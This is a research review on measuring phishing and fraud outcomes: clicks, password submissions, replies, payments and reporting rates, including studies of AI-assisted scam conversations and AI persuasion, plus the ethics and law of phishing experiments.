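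The experiment also shows that an intervention can affect clicks and dangerous actions differently. Employees in the training groups clicked 16% more often and took 27% more dangerous actions than the others. A study that recorded only clicks would have found a smaller harmful effect of training.

In Fortra's 2025 benchmark, a smaller share of those who clicked went on to submit a password. Of about 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, so about 37% of clickers submitted one.

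These figures come from a vendor, and the two rates may not count the same thing. Fortra reports that 8.20% of recipients in the gaming industry clicked and 16.39% completed a form, which is impossible if everyone who completed a form clicked first and each person is counted once. The rates may have different bases, or the form figure may include repeated submissions by the same person. If some campaigns had no form, the 37% would also understate how often people submitted one when they could.

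### Why the share of clickers who submit varies

The share of clickers who went on to submit a password differs by more than a factor of two between studies.

| Study | Event after the click | Share of clickers |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Submitted the form | 97% |
| Jagatic and colleagues, email from a friend | Entered a valid password | At most 90% |
| Lain and colleagues | Submitted credentials or enabled macros | 73% |
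| Baillon and colleagues, control group | Gave a password | About 67% |
| Mt. SAC | Submitted credentials | 44% |
| Braun and colleagues | Submitted data | 43% |
| Fortra | Submitted a password | About 37% |

The figure for Jagatic and colleagues combines their 72% success rate with a remark by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz that more than 80% of the recipients had followed the link.

Much of the variation may come from the lure, which determines who reaches the page and what they expect to find there. Snyder and colleagues' participants were waiting for a payment, and the email told them to log in to receive it, so they expected a login page. Someone who clicks on a vague offer out of curiosity has less reason to type a password and may become suspicious when a form appears.

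A more effective lure can therefore have a lower rate of submissions per click. Suppose one email gets clicks from 50 trusting people, of whom 40 submit a password. Another gets clicks from the same 50 plus 50 curious people, of whom 5 submit. The share of clickers who submit falls from 80% to 45%, even though the second email obtains five more passwords. The gain appears in submissions per message sent but not in submissions per click.

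Doubts about an email can also persist after the click. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, 76% of clicks led to a dangerous action among employees who saw no warning on the email, compared with 70% among those who saw a short warning and 69% among those who saw a detailed one. Employees who clicked despite a warning were a smaller and presumably less cautious group, yet they were slightly more likely to stop before the dangerous action.

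The page itself also affects whether people enter their passwords. Snyder and colleagues gave theirs a secure connection and an address similar to the university's, so the browser showed few signs of trouble. The first page at the Dutch ministry had a very basic design and an address unlike the ministry's own. But an unconvincing address does not always put people off. Jagatic and colleagues' page was clearly outside the university's domain, and they conclude that an email from a friend led students to overlook such clues.

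Miscounted clicks also change the conditional rate. If software made 8% of the recorded clicks, as SoSafe found on average, a measured rate of 44% would mean that 48% of the people who clicked made a submission. These studies also differ in their participants and in what they count as a submission, so comparing them cannot show how much of the variation comes from any one cause.

A count of submissions alone is equally hard to interpret. Caltech reported that more than 1,000 users had entered their credentials in a simulation, 260% more than in the previous one in early 2025. Without the click rates, nobody can tell whether the new email led more people to the page or a larger share of visitors entered their credentials.

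### The case for letting click rates run high

In Yahoo's *Phishing Test Click-Rate Metrics* (2021), Josh Schwartz of the company's security team argues that organisations should measure whether employees give away passwords or change payment details, because that is what attackers more often want. Most organisations instead try to reduce their click rate. He thinks this is the wrong goal because people have to click on links all day to do their work, and a click alone rarely causes harm if the organisation keeps its software up to date.

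Schwartz's team tries to make the click rate as high as possible, as an attacker would. It writes the most convincing emails that an outsider could realistically send, without deliberate spelling mistakes, but leaves the usual labels for external email in place. Every link leads to an imitation of the company's single sign-on page, where employees use one password to enter many systems. The team calculates submissions per visitor to the page and per email sent. Schwartz expects the first rate to exceed 50% at other organisations and says the second is typically between 0 and 20%. He regards employees who click but do not submit as successes.

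A high click rate also gives a more precise estimate of the submission rate among people who click. If researchers send 1,000 emails and 5% of recipients click, only 50 people reach the page. A submission rate of 50% among them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If 40% click, 400 people reach the page and the margin falls to about 5 points. But these 400 are a different group from the 50, so the more precise rate may not apply to a weaker lure.

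Schwartz's argument depends on what protects the organisation after a click. He accepts that organisations without a reliable way to update their software have a more urgent problem, and suggests they use phishing tests to get employees to install updates. To guard against employees submitting passwords, he recommends password managers and WebAuthn, a standard that lets people log in with a cryptographic key tied to the real site's address. An employee who logs in only with such a key has no password to type into a fake page.

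## How are replies, payments and other requested actions measured?

Some fraud works through conversation instead of a link, and a security key does not stop an accountant from paying a false invoice. Researchers studying this kind of fraud can easily count first replies, but they cannot take participants' money by deception, so they need another outcome to record in place of payment.

### Counting and coding replies

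Researchers record replies by sending the lure from an address they control and monitoring its mailbox. If they give each recipient a slightly different reply address, they can also identify people who answer from a private account. As with clicks, a colleague who responds to a forwarded copy will look like the original recipient. The mailbox also doesn't record people who phone the supposed sender to check.

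Some replies are automatic, such as out-of-office notices and helpdesk acknowledgements. Mail programs usually mark these in the header, technical information that readers don't normally see, so a filter can remove most of them. Someone then has to read the rest and decide what each one means.

| Reply | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An out-of-office notice | The address is in use |
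| Sceptical | A demand for proof of identity | The recipient read the message and doubted it |
| Open | A question about which invoice to pay | The conversation can continue |
| Promise | An offer to make the transfer that afternoon | The recipient says they will comply |
| Compliance | The requested code or document | The recipient has done what the attacker wanted |

Some replies are hard to classify. "Who is this?" may express suspicion or interest, so two people should code the replies independently, using written rules and without knowing which lure each reply answers. Mail programs often quote the original message under the reply, so the researchers have to remove the quotation first. Wright and Marett avoided most of these difficulties by asking students for a secret code, so that replies could be classified by whether they contained it.

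Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, coded telephone conversations similarly. They invented a government agency and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of 86. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing but did not know about this experiment. Letters, emails and calls from a live agent warned them of suspicious activity on a file linked to their retirement benefits.

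The researchers sorted people into three groups. The first (441 people) neither answered the agent's calls nor phoned the number in the letter. The second (97) spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no personal information. Refusing to cooperate or asking what the agency was counted as scepticism. The third (106), which the researchers called "conversion", spoke to the agent without scepticism, confirmed that they had not changed their account, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, even after voicing doubts.

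If Yu and colleagues had counted everyone who spoke to the agent as a success, their rate would have been 31.5%, almost twice the 16.4% who converted. The sceptics scored 80% on a test of financial literacy, compared with 75% for people who never spoke to the agent and 73% for those who converted. This suggests that some people who respond to a fraud are among the hardest to defraud, although the differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people with dementia.

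### Why fewer replies can earn more

A fraudster may not want as many replies as possible. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) starts with emails that promise a share of a fortune held in West Africa. On a website that catalogued such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. This was puzzling because Nigeria was by then so closely associated with fraud that any other country would have seemed a better choice.

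Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes work. Most people who reply will eventually realise it is a scam, and the scammer's effort is then wasted. An absurd story discourages these people from replying, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

He treats this as a classification problem. Of *N* people, a share *d* are viable, meaning they would eventually pay if the scammer pursued them. A viable person brings a net gain *G*, and a conversation with anyone else loses *C*. The scammer pursues a share *tp* of the viable people (true positives) and a share *fp* of the others (false positives). The expected return is then:

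return = (*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*) × *N*

If the scammer talks to everyone who replies, the wording of the email determines *tp* and *fp*, and a more plausible email raises both. Because viable people are rare, even a small rise in *fp* can add thousands of useless conversations and cost more than the extra victims bring in.

Suppose a scammer can send either of two lures to the same million people. The scammer nets $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 in labour on each fruitless conversation.

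| | Plausible lure | Far-fetched lure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 | 10 |
| Gain from victims | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of fruitless conversations | $39,600 | $1,800 |
| Profit | $400 | $18,200 |

The far-fetched lure gets a twentieth of the other lure's replies and half its victims, but earns about 45 times as much. A study that counted replies would rank the other lure as more dangerous, which is wrong if danger is measured by the earnings of a scammer who has to pay for labour. The ranking is right if the aim is to limit the number of victims, but it exaggerates the difference, since 20 times as many replies produce only twice as many payments.

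Herley did not test his explanation by sending competing emails. The pattern in the catalogue fits his explanation, but scammers may also have copied one another's texts without calculating anything. The argument that replies differ in value does not depend on whether scammers chose Nigeria deliberately.

### What changes when AI makes conversation cheap

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that to make money from a large population, attackers need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or an efficient way to find the people worth attacking. A far-fetched email is one way to find them. AI could instead lower the cost of talking to everyone.

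In *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that testing whether chatbots write better phishing emails misses the larger risk, because scams are limited by the labour of persuading people who have already replied. If a chatbot does that work, one person can run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once and use a subtler story that appeals to more people.

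If AI cuts the cost of a fruitless conversation in the example from $20 to $1 and nothing else changes, the plausible lure earns $38,020 and the far-fetched one $19,910, so the scammer should switch to the plausible lure. The two are equally profitable when a fruitless conversation costs about $10.60.

The same change makes it worthwhile to pursue groups in which far fewer people will pay. Talking to everyone who replies is profitable if the share who will pay is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*), which is about 1 in 100 at $20 per conversation and 1 in 2,000 at $1. Cheaper conversations also reduce the risk of running out of money before the first success. Herley considers an attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The chance of this attacker spending everything without finding a victim is about 60%, but it falls close to zero at $1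 per attempt.

Replies remain a poor measure of a lure's earnings even if conversation costs the attacker nothing. The plausible lure would then earn twice as much as the far-fetched one but draw 20 times as many replies. AI might also persuade a larger share of the people who reply, and a study that measured only first replies would miss that part of the uplift.

It is less clear how far scammers have moved in this direction. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Workers in these operations befriend people online for weeks before steering them towards fake investments, and many are victims of human trafficking. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 mentioned using ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. But the researchers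 received no reports of AI running the whole trust-building stage by itself, and insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than automated access to the models. That may already have changed, since the researchers expected falling prices to speed up automation.

Some of the cost may be harder to remove. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, which consist mostly of scripted text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money, a stage insiders considered too important to automate.

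The interviews also show that scammers continue to sort people after the first reply. Workers ask about a person's job, family and investments, and drop those who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts. To estimate the value of a reply, a researcher would have to know how many people remain after this sorting.

Defenders can waste scammers' effort by creating more fruitless conversations. Herley suggested adding plausible targets who never pay, and AI also makes these decoys easier to produce. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* reports that BeeSafe AI, a security company, tracked more than 1,000 conversations between scammers and its invented personas, lasting seven or eight days on average. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes another system for engaging scammers, built because long conversations are hard to investigate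 at scale. These systems can record what real fraudsters ask for and when, but not how often real people agree.

### Stated intentions and disclosed information

The easiest substitute for measuring payment is to ask people what they would do. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, participants read a fraudulent prize letter and said whether they intended to comply. The study could not verify whether anyone would actually have phoned to claim the prize.

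A message's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in two experiments with 14,779 people. The behaviours included signing real petitions and giving money to charity. AI had sizeable effects on behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence that these correlated with its effects on attitudes.

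The experiment with the invented government agency measured whether people actually disclosed information. Of the 644 participants the agent tried to call, about 12% gave personal information and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among the 203 who spoke to the agent, those figures were about 38% and 16%.

The 106 "conversions" include people who disclosed nothing, because answering without scepticism was enough to count as one. Nearly three quarters of the 106 gave personal information, so using the conversion rate to measure disclosure would overstate it by about a third.

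Someone who discloses four digits has not yet lost money. The fraudster would still have to use the information to get into an account, or persuade the victim to make a transfer, and a bank or relative might intervene first. But Yu and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because real fraudsters impersonate agencies that exist.

The study also provides little evidence about email. Only 223 participants had an email address on file, of whom 143 opened the message and 8 clicked the link. The website recorded 246 visits during the experiment, but the researchers could identify only visitors who typed in a code from the letter or email, which came to just 20 participants.

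### Following a harmless instruction

Gressel and colleagues compared AI and human operators by asking people to install a harmless app. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a person and an AI agent pretending to be a person, for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

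Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The AI agent used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with software that added delays and typing errors. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install an app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

With 22 participants, these percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partner's. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the same people complied with both requests. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, an exact test for paired data gives a *p*-value of 0.03. If none of them did, the *p*-value is 0.18, and a difference this large would not be unusual even if the two partners were equally persuasive.

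The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Randomly assigning the apps to the partners would have removed this problem. The human partners were also less experienced than real scammers. They had six hours of training and took part as a regular work duty, and Gressel and colleagues accept that professional scammers would probably do better.

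Installing an app resembles a real step in these frauds, which often require victims to install a fake investment platform. But the participants risked no money, and a free app is easy to delete. The study also required them to keep talking, whereas many real targets would stop answering in the first few days. A real operation would lose or drop those people before making its request. Its success rate among the remaining targets could therefore be higher than in the experiment, even if its rate among everyone contacted was much lower.

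### Giving away real money

Charitable donations come closer to a payment because participants give up money they could keep. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional fundraisers from a British company that had previously raised money for Save the Children. The 2,888 participants, recruited online, chatted by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a fundraiser, or, in a control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. They were not told whether their partner was human. Afterwards they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

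Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). This is much stronger evidence than the result for the apps.

The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from dividing 21.3 by 6.6. Both figures are increases over the control group, whose members could also donate, so the ratio of total donations would be smaller. For example, if the control group had given 30 pence on average, the totals would be about 51 and 37 pence, a ratio of 1.4. In a fraud the two ratios would be nearly the same, because hardly anyone sends money to a stranger who hasn't asked for it.

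The size of the advantage also depends on whether researchers count donors or money. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the fundraisers. Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence higher. A study that recorded only whether people paid would have missed much of the effect, and a fraud study could do the same if AI persuaded victims to send larger sums.

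Unlike a fraudulent payment, the donation came from a small bonus that participants had just received and went to a well-known charity. Nobody had to conceal the purpose of the payment, so participants had no deception to discover. They could also donate through the study's platform without having to arrange a bank transfer. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at risk.

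AI's advantage may also depend on writing long messages quickly. In another of the paper's experiments, on political attitudes, AI was more persuasive than experienced debaters who had been coached. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own. They did not repeat this test with donations. If the result carries over to fraud, AI would help less in a scam that imitates a busy executive's brief emails than in one where a friendly stranger can write at length.

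About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and let them choose again. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on these donations. The lack of a detectable later effect would matter little to a fraudster who collects the money during the first conversation, but more to one who needs the victim to keep paying for months.

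## What does the reporting rate add?

Clicks, passwords and payments show how far an attack gets with one person. A report can protect other people too, because the security team can delete the email from every inbox and block the landing page. The reporting rate, the usual measure of this defence, does not show when reports arrive or how many people have given away a password by then.

### Why reporting is not the reverse of clicking

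More than four in five simulated phishes were neither clicked on nor reported by employees at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied. Groups with similar click rates can report at very different rates. In Fortra's benchmark, about 13% of recipients clicked in both the insurance and defence industries, but 0.4% reported the email in insurance and 24.8% in defence. Some of the lowest figures may reflect missing data. Fortra gives a reporting rate of 0.00% for the Middle East and for broadcasting, which would be surprising unless those organisations had no reporting button or the platform did not record its use.

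The same event can make people more likely to click and more likely to report. Hydari and colleagues estimated how clicking on one simulated phish and then seeing a training page changed what an employee did with the next one. In their main model, the chance of clicking rose by 7.1 percentage points and the chance of reporting by 0.8, although they treat the click estimate as an upper bound.

In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 6% of employees who took a dangerous action reported the email immediately afterwards. This figure covers only employees who had not seen the training page, because the page revealed that the email was a test. Nearly all of those who reported it ticked the box to say that they had visited the link or opened the attachment. But the box is a poor substitute for a click log, because in 13% of all reports of simulated phishes, the employee had ticked it without doing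 either.

A late report is still useful. If someone submits a password and reports the email two minutes later, the IT department may be able to change the password before the attacker uses it.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Recipients who report the email | Includes people who had already given away a password |
| Safe handling | Recipients who report without clicking | Leaves out useful late reports |
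| Time to first report | Time from delivery to the earliest report | Depends on how many people received the email |
| Accuracy of reports | Share of reported emails that are malicious | Depends on how much malicious mail people receive |
| False positive rate | Employees who report a legitimate email | Requires legitimate emails in the test |

*Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021), a review of such measures, lists the average time to report instead of the time to the first report. The two measures can rank emails in opposite orders. If three people report one email after 2, 300 and 400 minutes, the average is 234 minutes. If three people report another after 60, 70 and 80 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, but the security team learns of the attack 58 minutes later than it did with the first email.

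### How quickly and accurately employees report

Participants in Lain and colleagues' study reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated phishes, or 9.4%. About 10% of these reports arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The number of reports per lure ranged from 832 to 2,538, but the researchers found no significant difference between lures in how quickly reports arrived.

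Employees did not tire of reporting during the 15 months. About 29% of participants reported at least one email, and most of them reported only a few. People who received confirmation that they had correctly reported a phish later reported more than people who heard back only when they were wrong. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers moved employees who had only ever reported legitimate mail into the second group, so part of the difference may come from who was in each group.

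On average, 68% of reports were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as accurate. These figures appear to include the simulated phishes, which made up most of the reports and were correct by definition. Of the 7,191 other emails reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The remaining 1,289 (18%) were more dangerous. Software sorted most of these reports, so IT staff handled only about 1.5 emails a day.

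*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that staff had reported at a bank with about 60,000 employees. An outside company had classified each email.

| Classification | Share of reported emails |
|---|---|
| No threat | 34.8% |
| Malicious | 26.1% |
| Simulated phish | 23.4% |
| Suspicious, best ignored | 13.3% |
| Too little information to classify | 2.5% |

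Of the reported emails that weren't simulated phishes, 45% were harmless, close to the 49% at Lain and colleagues' company. Many of these reports were understandable. One spike in December came from a genuine email telling employees their passwords had expired and they had 60 minutes to change them.

Reporting a harmless email delays the employee, because the bank's button moves the message to the deleted folder and the employee has to wait for the verdict and retrieve it before acting on it. Reports of harmless mail also seemed to rise during and after a company-wide simulation, while reports of malicious mail did not. Simulations might make people more suspicious of email in general, although there was no comparison group and the December email contributed to the rise.

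Doing and colleagues had data only on reported emails, so they could not calculate what share of malicious emails employees missed. About 500 people, less than 1% of the bank's workforce, reported an email in a typical week. The researchers suggest that this may be enough, since arguably only one person needs to alert the bank to an attack.

### The chance that at least one person reports

Suppose that *N* people receive the same email and that each reports it with probability *r*. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *r*. If the recipients decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

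chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

With the 5.62% reporting rate at Hydari and colleagues' university, the chance of at least one report is 44% for 10 recipients, about 94% for 50 and 99.7% for 100. Even a low reporting rate will usually expose a mass mailing, but it offers little protection against spear phishing, because an email sent to one person has only a 5.62% chance of being reported. An attacker who sends everyone a different text can get a similar advantage, unless the security team can connect the messages through something they share, such as the address of the landing page.

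The formula can be badly wrong if recipients' chances of reporting are not independent. It still works when some people report more than others, as long as the attacker picks recipients at random from a large workforce. But attackers often target a single team, whose members may have had the same training or may all lack a reporting button. Suppose half the teams never report and members of the other half report 11.24% of the time. The average is still 5.62%, but an email to 50 people in one randomly chosen team has only a 50% chance of being reported.

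Recipients also influence one another. Someone who spots the phish may warn colleagues, who then see no need to report it. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which people do nothing because they expect someone else to act. If recipients do this, *r* may fall as *N* rises.

A few reliable reporters can make up for a low average reporting rate. At the university, employees who had reported one simulated phish reported the next one 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else. If five recipients had reported the previous phish, the chance that at least one of them would report the next is about 94%, roughly the same as for 50 average employees.

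One report may not be enough if the security team receives many false alarms and waits for a second report before acting. With 50 recipients and a reporting rate of 5.62%, the chance of at least two reports is 78%, and the chance of at least three is 54%.

### Victims before the first report

A report can only protect people who haven't yet fallen for the email, so early reports are more useful. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 employees of a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Their own counts suggest a lower range of 6 to 17 per hundred, since each email went to 14,733 people and drew between 832 and 2,538 reports. If a tenth of those reports arrive within five minutes, the chance that at least one of 100 employees reports the email in that time is 43% for the least reported email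 and 82% for the most reported.

The reporting rate can also rank two emails in the wrong order. In the invented example below, a company sends emails A and B to 1,000 employees each at 9:00. Both emails obtain passwords at the same pace. Email B promises a confirmation within 45 minutes, and people become suspicious only when it fails to arrive.

| Time | Passwords submitted to each email | Reports of A | Reports of B |
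|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9:25 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 9:45 | 27 | 14 | 1 |
| 10:05 | 33 | 19 | 30 |
| End of day | 50 | 40 | 80 |

The table covers the whole day because nobody removes the emails in a simulation. Suppose the security team in a real attack removed each email 20 minutes after the first report. Email A would disappear at 9:25, after collecting 18 passwords, and email B at 10:05, after collecting 33. Email B would do more harm, even though twice as many people eventually report it. Counting the victims before the first report (6 for A and 27 for B) correctly ranks B as more harmful, while the reporting rate (4% for A and 8% for B) would make A look worse.

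Some organisations combine reports and mistakes into one number. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes an exercise in which 26% of participants clicked, 17% entered data and 11% reported. The researchers calculated a "resilience factor" of −1.5, which seems to be 17 divided by 11, with a minus sign because mistakes outnumbered reports.

If people submit data and report at the same pace, this ratio is the average number of victims before the first report in a large campaign. Let *s* be the share of recipients who submit data and *r* the share who report, ignoring anyone who does both. Each person who does one or the other is a victim with probability *s*/(*s* + *r*), so this average is *s*/*r*, or about 1.5 in this exercise. But the ratio contains no information about time. It is 1.25 for email A and 0.6 for email B, which makes B look safer.

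### What happens after a report

The example assumed that the security team acts within 20 minutes. People who report phishing to outside organisations may wait much longer. Sun, Kokulu and colleagues (2024), in *From Victims to Defenders*, built 646 harmless imitation phishing sites to test the response to such reports. They reported 546 to the companies that the sites impersonated, all among the 100 largest in the United States, and the other 100 by forwarding text messages to 7726, a US number for reporting spam.

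Nobody visited 28.5% of the reported sites. Google's blocklist, which the major browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages, eventually included 13.9% of all the reported sites. Whether Google listed a site depended heavily on where the researchers sent the report. Google listed 73% of the sites reported to 7726, half of them within 3.6 hours, but only 3.3% of those reported to companies by email.

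These figures may understate the response. Some companies asked the hosting provider to take a site down instead, but the provider knew about the experiment and left the sites online. An employer can act more directly than these companies because it controls its employees' inboxes.

Sun and colleagues also asked 89 people recruited online to imagine receiving a phishing message and to look for a place to report it, if they wanted to. Fifteen chose not to. The published reasons appear to come from 13 of them. Six thought reporting took too much effort, and five doubted it would achieve anything. Others said it was not their problem, or that they would report an attack only if it happened more than once. These numbers are too small to rank the reasons, and people may report more readily in a paid study than in daily life.

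Doubts about the value of reporting were partly justified, since only four companies confirmed that a message the researchers had reported was phishing, and none told them that a site had been blocked. A low reporting rate may therefore mean that people recognised the message as phishing but saw no point in reporting it. An organisation that answers every report might raise its rate without its employees getting any better at spotting phishing.

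### Comparing two lures

Two emails with the same click rate can do different amounts of harm if people report one of them less often. Suppose each goes to 50 people, who report the first 8% of the time and the second 2%. The chance that nobody reports the email, leaving it in inboxes until some other defence catches it, is about 1.5% for the first and 36% for the second. AI-written emails could likewise do more harm than human-written ones without drawing more clicks, if they gave recipients fewer reasons to be suspicious.

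To detect such a difference, researchers need to log the time of every report and every submission in each arm. Comparing only the first reports is unreliable because each campaign has just one, and a single alert employee can determine when it comes. Researchers can get a steadier estimate by repeatedly drawing random groups of, say, 50 recipients from the log and counting the victims before the first report in each group. This shows how the lure would perform in a smaller attack, but it assumes that colleagues act independently.

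Warnings between colleagues can make a difference between the arms harder to detect. If people in one arm recognise the phish and tell everyone in the office, clicks may also fall in the other arm. In the exercise that produced the resilience factor, nine employees asked the support team whether the email was genuine phishing. The team told them about the exercise but asked them to keep it from their colleagues. This protects the measurement but also suppresses warnings that would have reduced the harm from a real attack.

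## Which outcomes do ethics boards and the law allow?

Ethics boards judge each phishing study by its risks, not by a general list of permitted outcomes, and decide whether the researchers may deceive participants or go without their consent. Boards have approved studies that recorded clicks, and at least one that checked whether people had entered a valid password. The law sets firmer limits on logging in to a victim's account or taking money, as a real attacker would do next.

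### Research without consent in the United States

Federal regulations known as the Common Rule normally require researchers to describe a study to participants and obtain their consent. A phishing experiment cannot do this in full, since people who expect a fake email will look out for it. Section 46.116 of the regulations (45 CFR 46.116) lets a board alter the consent process, for instance by allowing researchers to hide a study's purpose, or waive consent entirely. The board first has to find that:

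- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use it in another form;
- the waiver or alteration will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

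Minimal risk means that harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. This definition favours phishing studies, because people with email accounts already receive real phishing and a harmless imitation adds little danger. The argument is weaker if the message uses a friend's name or the landing page stores passwords.

Whether a study is practicable without a waiver depends on how much a warning would change people's behaviour. In *Social Phishing*, the Indiana University experiment that emailed students in their friends' names, the researchers said they could not brief participants beforehand without affecting the outcome. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research centre in San Diego, questions this kind of reasoning. People who know they are being studied may behave differently for an hour,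 but they might not for a year. Researchers could measure the effect of consent instead of assuming it, and even an underestimate of people's vulnerability could be useful to policymakers.

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. As CAIDA notes, a company that tests its own employees does not need a board's approval. Researchers who later receive the company's records without names may not need consent, because US rules generally do not treat the analysis of unidentifiable records as research on human subjects. Working with an employer's logs is therefore much easier than running a new experiment, but researchers can study only the outcomes the employer recorded.

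### Whether to tell people afterwards

Universities can be stricter about debriefing than the federal regulation. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* calls for a complete debriefing "whenever possible", while the regulation's wording is "whenever appropriate". The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) makes debriefing mandatory in any study that uses deception. Researchers there have to explain the hypothesis, how they deceived participants and why they needed to.

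Finn and Jakobsson (2007), in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, questioned whether researchers should always debrief participants. Finn had reviewed phishing experiments for an ethics board, and Jakobsson had run them. They argued that a fake attack should not harm anyone if the researchers protect whatever information people disclose, but that telling people about the attack might. In their view, people have no absolute right to know the truth. Indiana's board had approved Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's auction-site experiment without debriefing because it considered debriefing the only step that could harm participants.

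CAIDA replied that this argument is self-defeating, because if people would be upset to learn that researchers deceived them, that is a reason to doubt the deception, and never telling them deceives them further. Skipping the debriefing also removes evidence of harm, since people who never learn of an experiment cannot complain about it or ask the researchers to delete their data.

In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments*, Resnik and Finn (2018) argue that researchers can run these experiments ethically without ordinary consent if they minimise risks, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and debrief them afterwards. Offering an opt-out means announcing the study in some form, which could affect the results more than debriefing does.

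The Menlo Report (2012), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts research ethics to computing. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing it against benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. It has no legal force, but it recommends that researchers consider everyone a study affects, which in a phishing experiment includes the company named in the email and the people whose addresses the researchers imitate.

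### Data protection and staff councils in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any record that links a click to an identifiable person. Consent is one of six legal grounds for keeping such a record. A university may be able to rely on its public tasks instead, and a company on its legitimate interest in security. Consent may not be valid when an employer asks for it, because employees may feel unable to refuse.

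Deception is harder to reconcile with the GDPR's duty to tell people what data researchers collect about them. Article 14 makes an exception when telling them would seriously impair the research, but it covers only data from other sources, such as a web page about the participant. Article 13, which covers data collected directly from the person, has no such exception, although national law may add one. Announcing a phishing exercise in general terms may satisfy part of the duty without revealing which emails are fake.

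Employees' representatives may also have a say. Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm explain in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff* that most simulations measure how well people do their work. German employers therefore have to consult the works council, which represents staff, before they covertly assess employees. Data protection rules may also prevent the employer from identifying individuals. Researchers can then publish a click rate for the whole organisation but may not be able to tell whether the same people clicked repeatedly.

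### Unauthorised access, impersonation and trademarks

Researchers remain subject to criminal law even when an ethics board waives consent. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, so a researcher who logs in to a participant's account with a password obtained by deception would risk prosecution. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy covers testing computers for flaws and does not make it lawful to log in to a participant's account.

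California's Anti-Phishing Act of 2005 makes it unlawful to pose online as a business without its approval and ask people for identifying information, such as passwords. The law does not require an intent to steal, so a phishing study might break it even if the study's page discards what people type.

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz spoke to eBay only after their experiment. According to ARN, a technology news site, eBay officials reacted positively because the results could help improve security. A few months later, criminals began using the same attack on a large scale. The researchers feared that they had caused this, but it turned out that the attack had already been in use. A company's approval after the event is a poor basis for planning a study, because another company might have sued.

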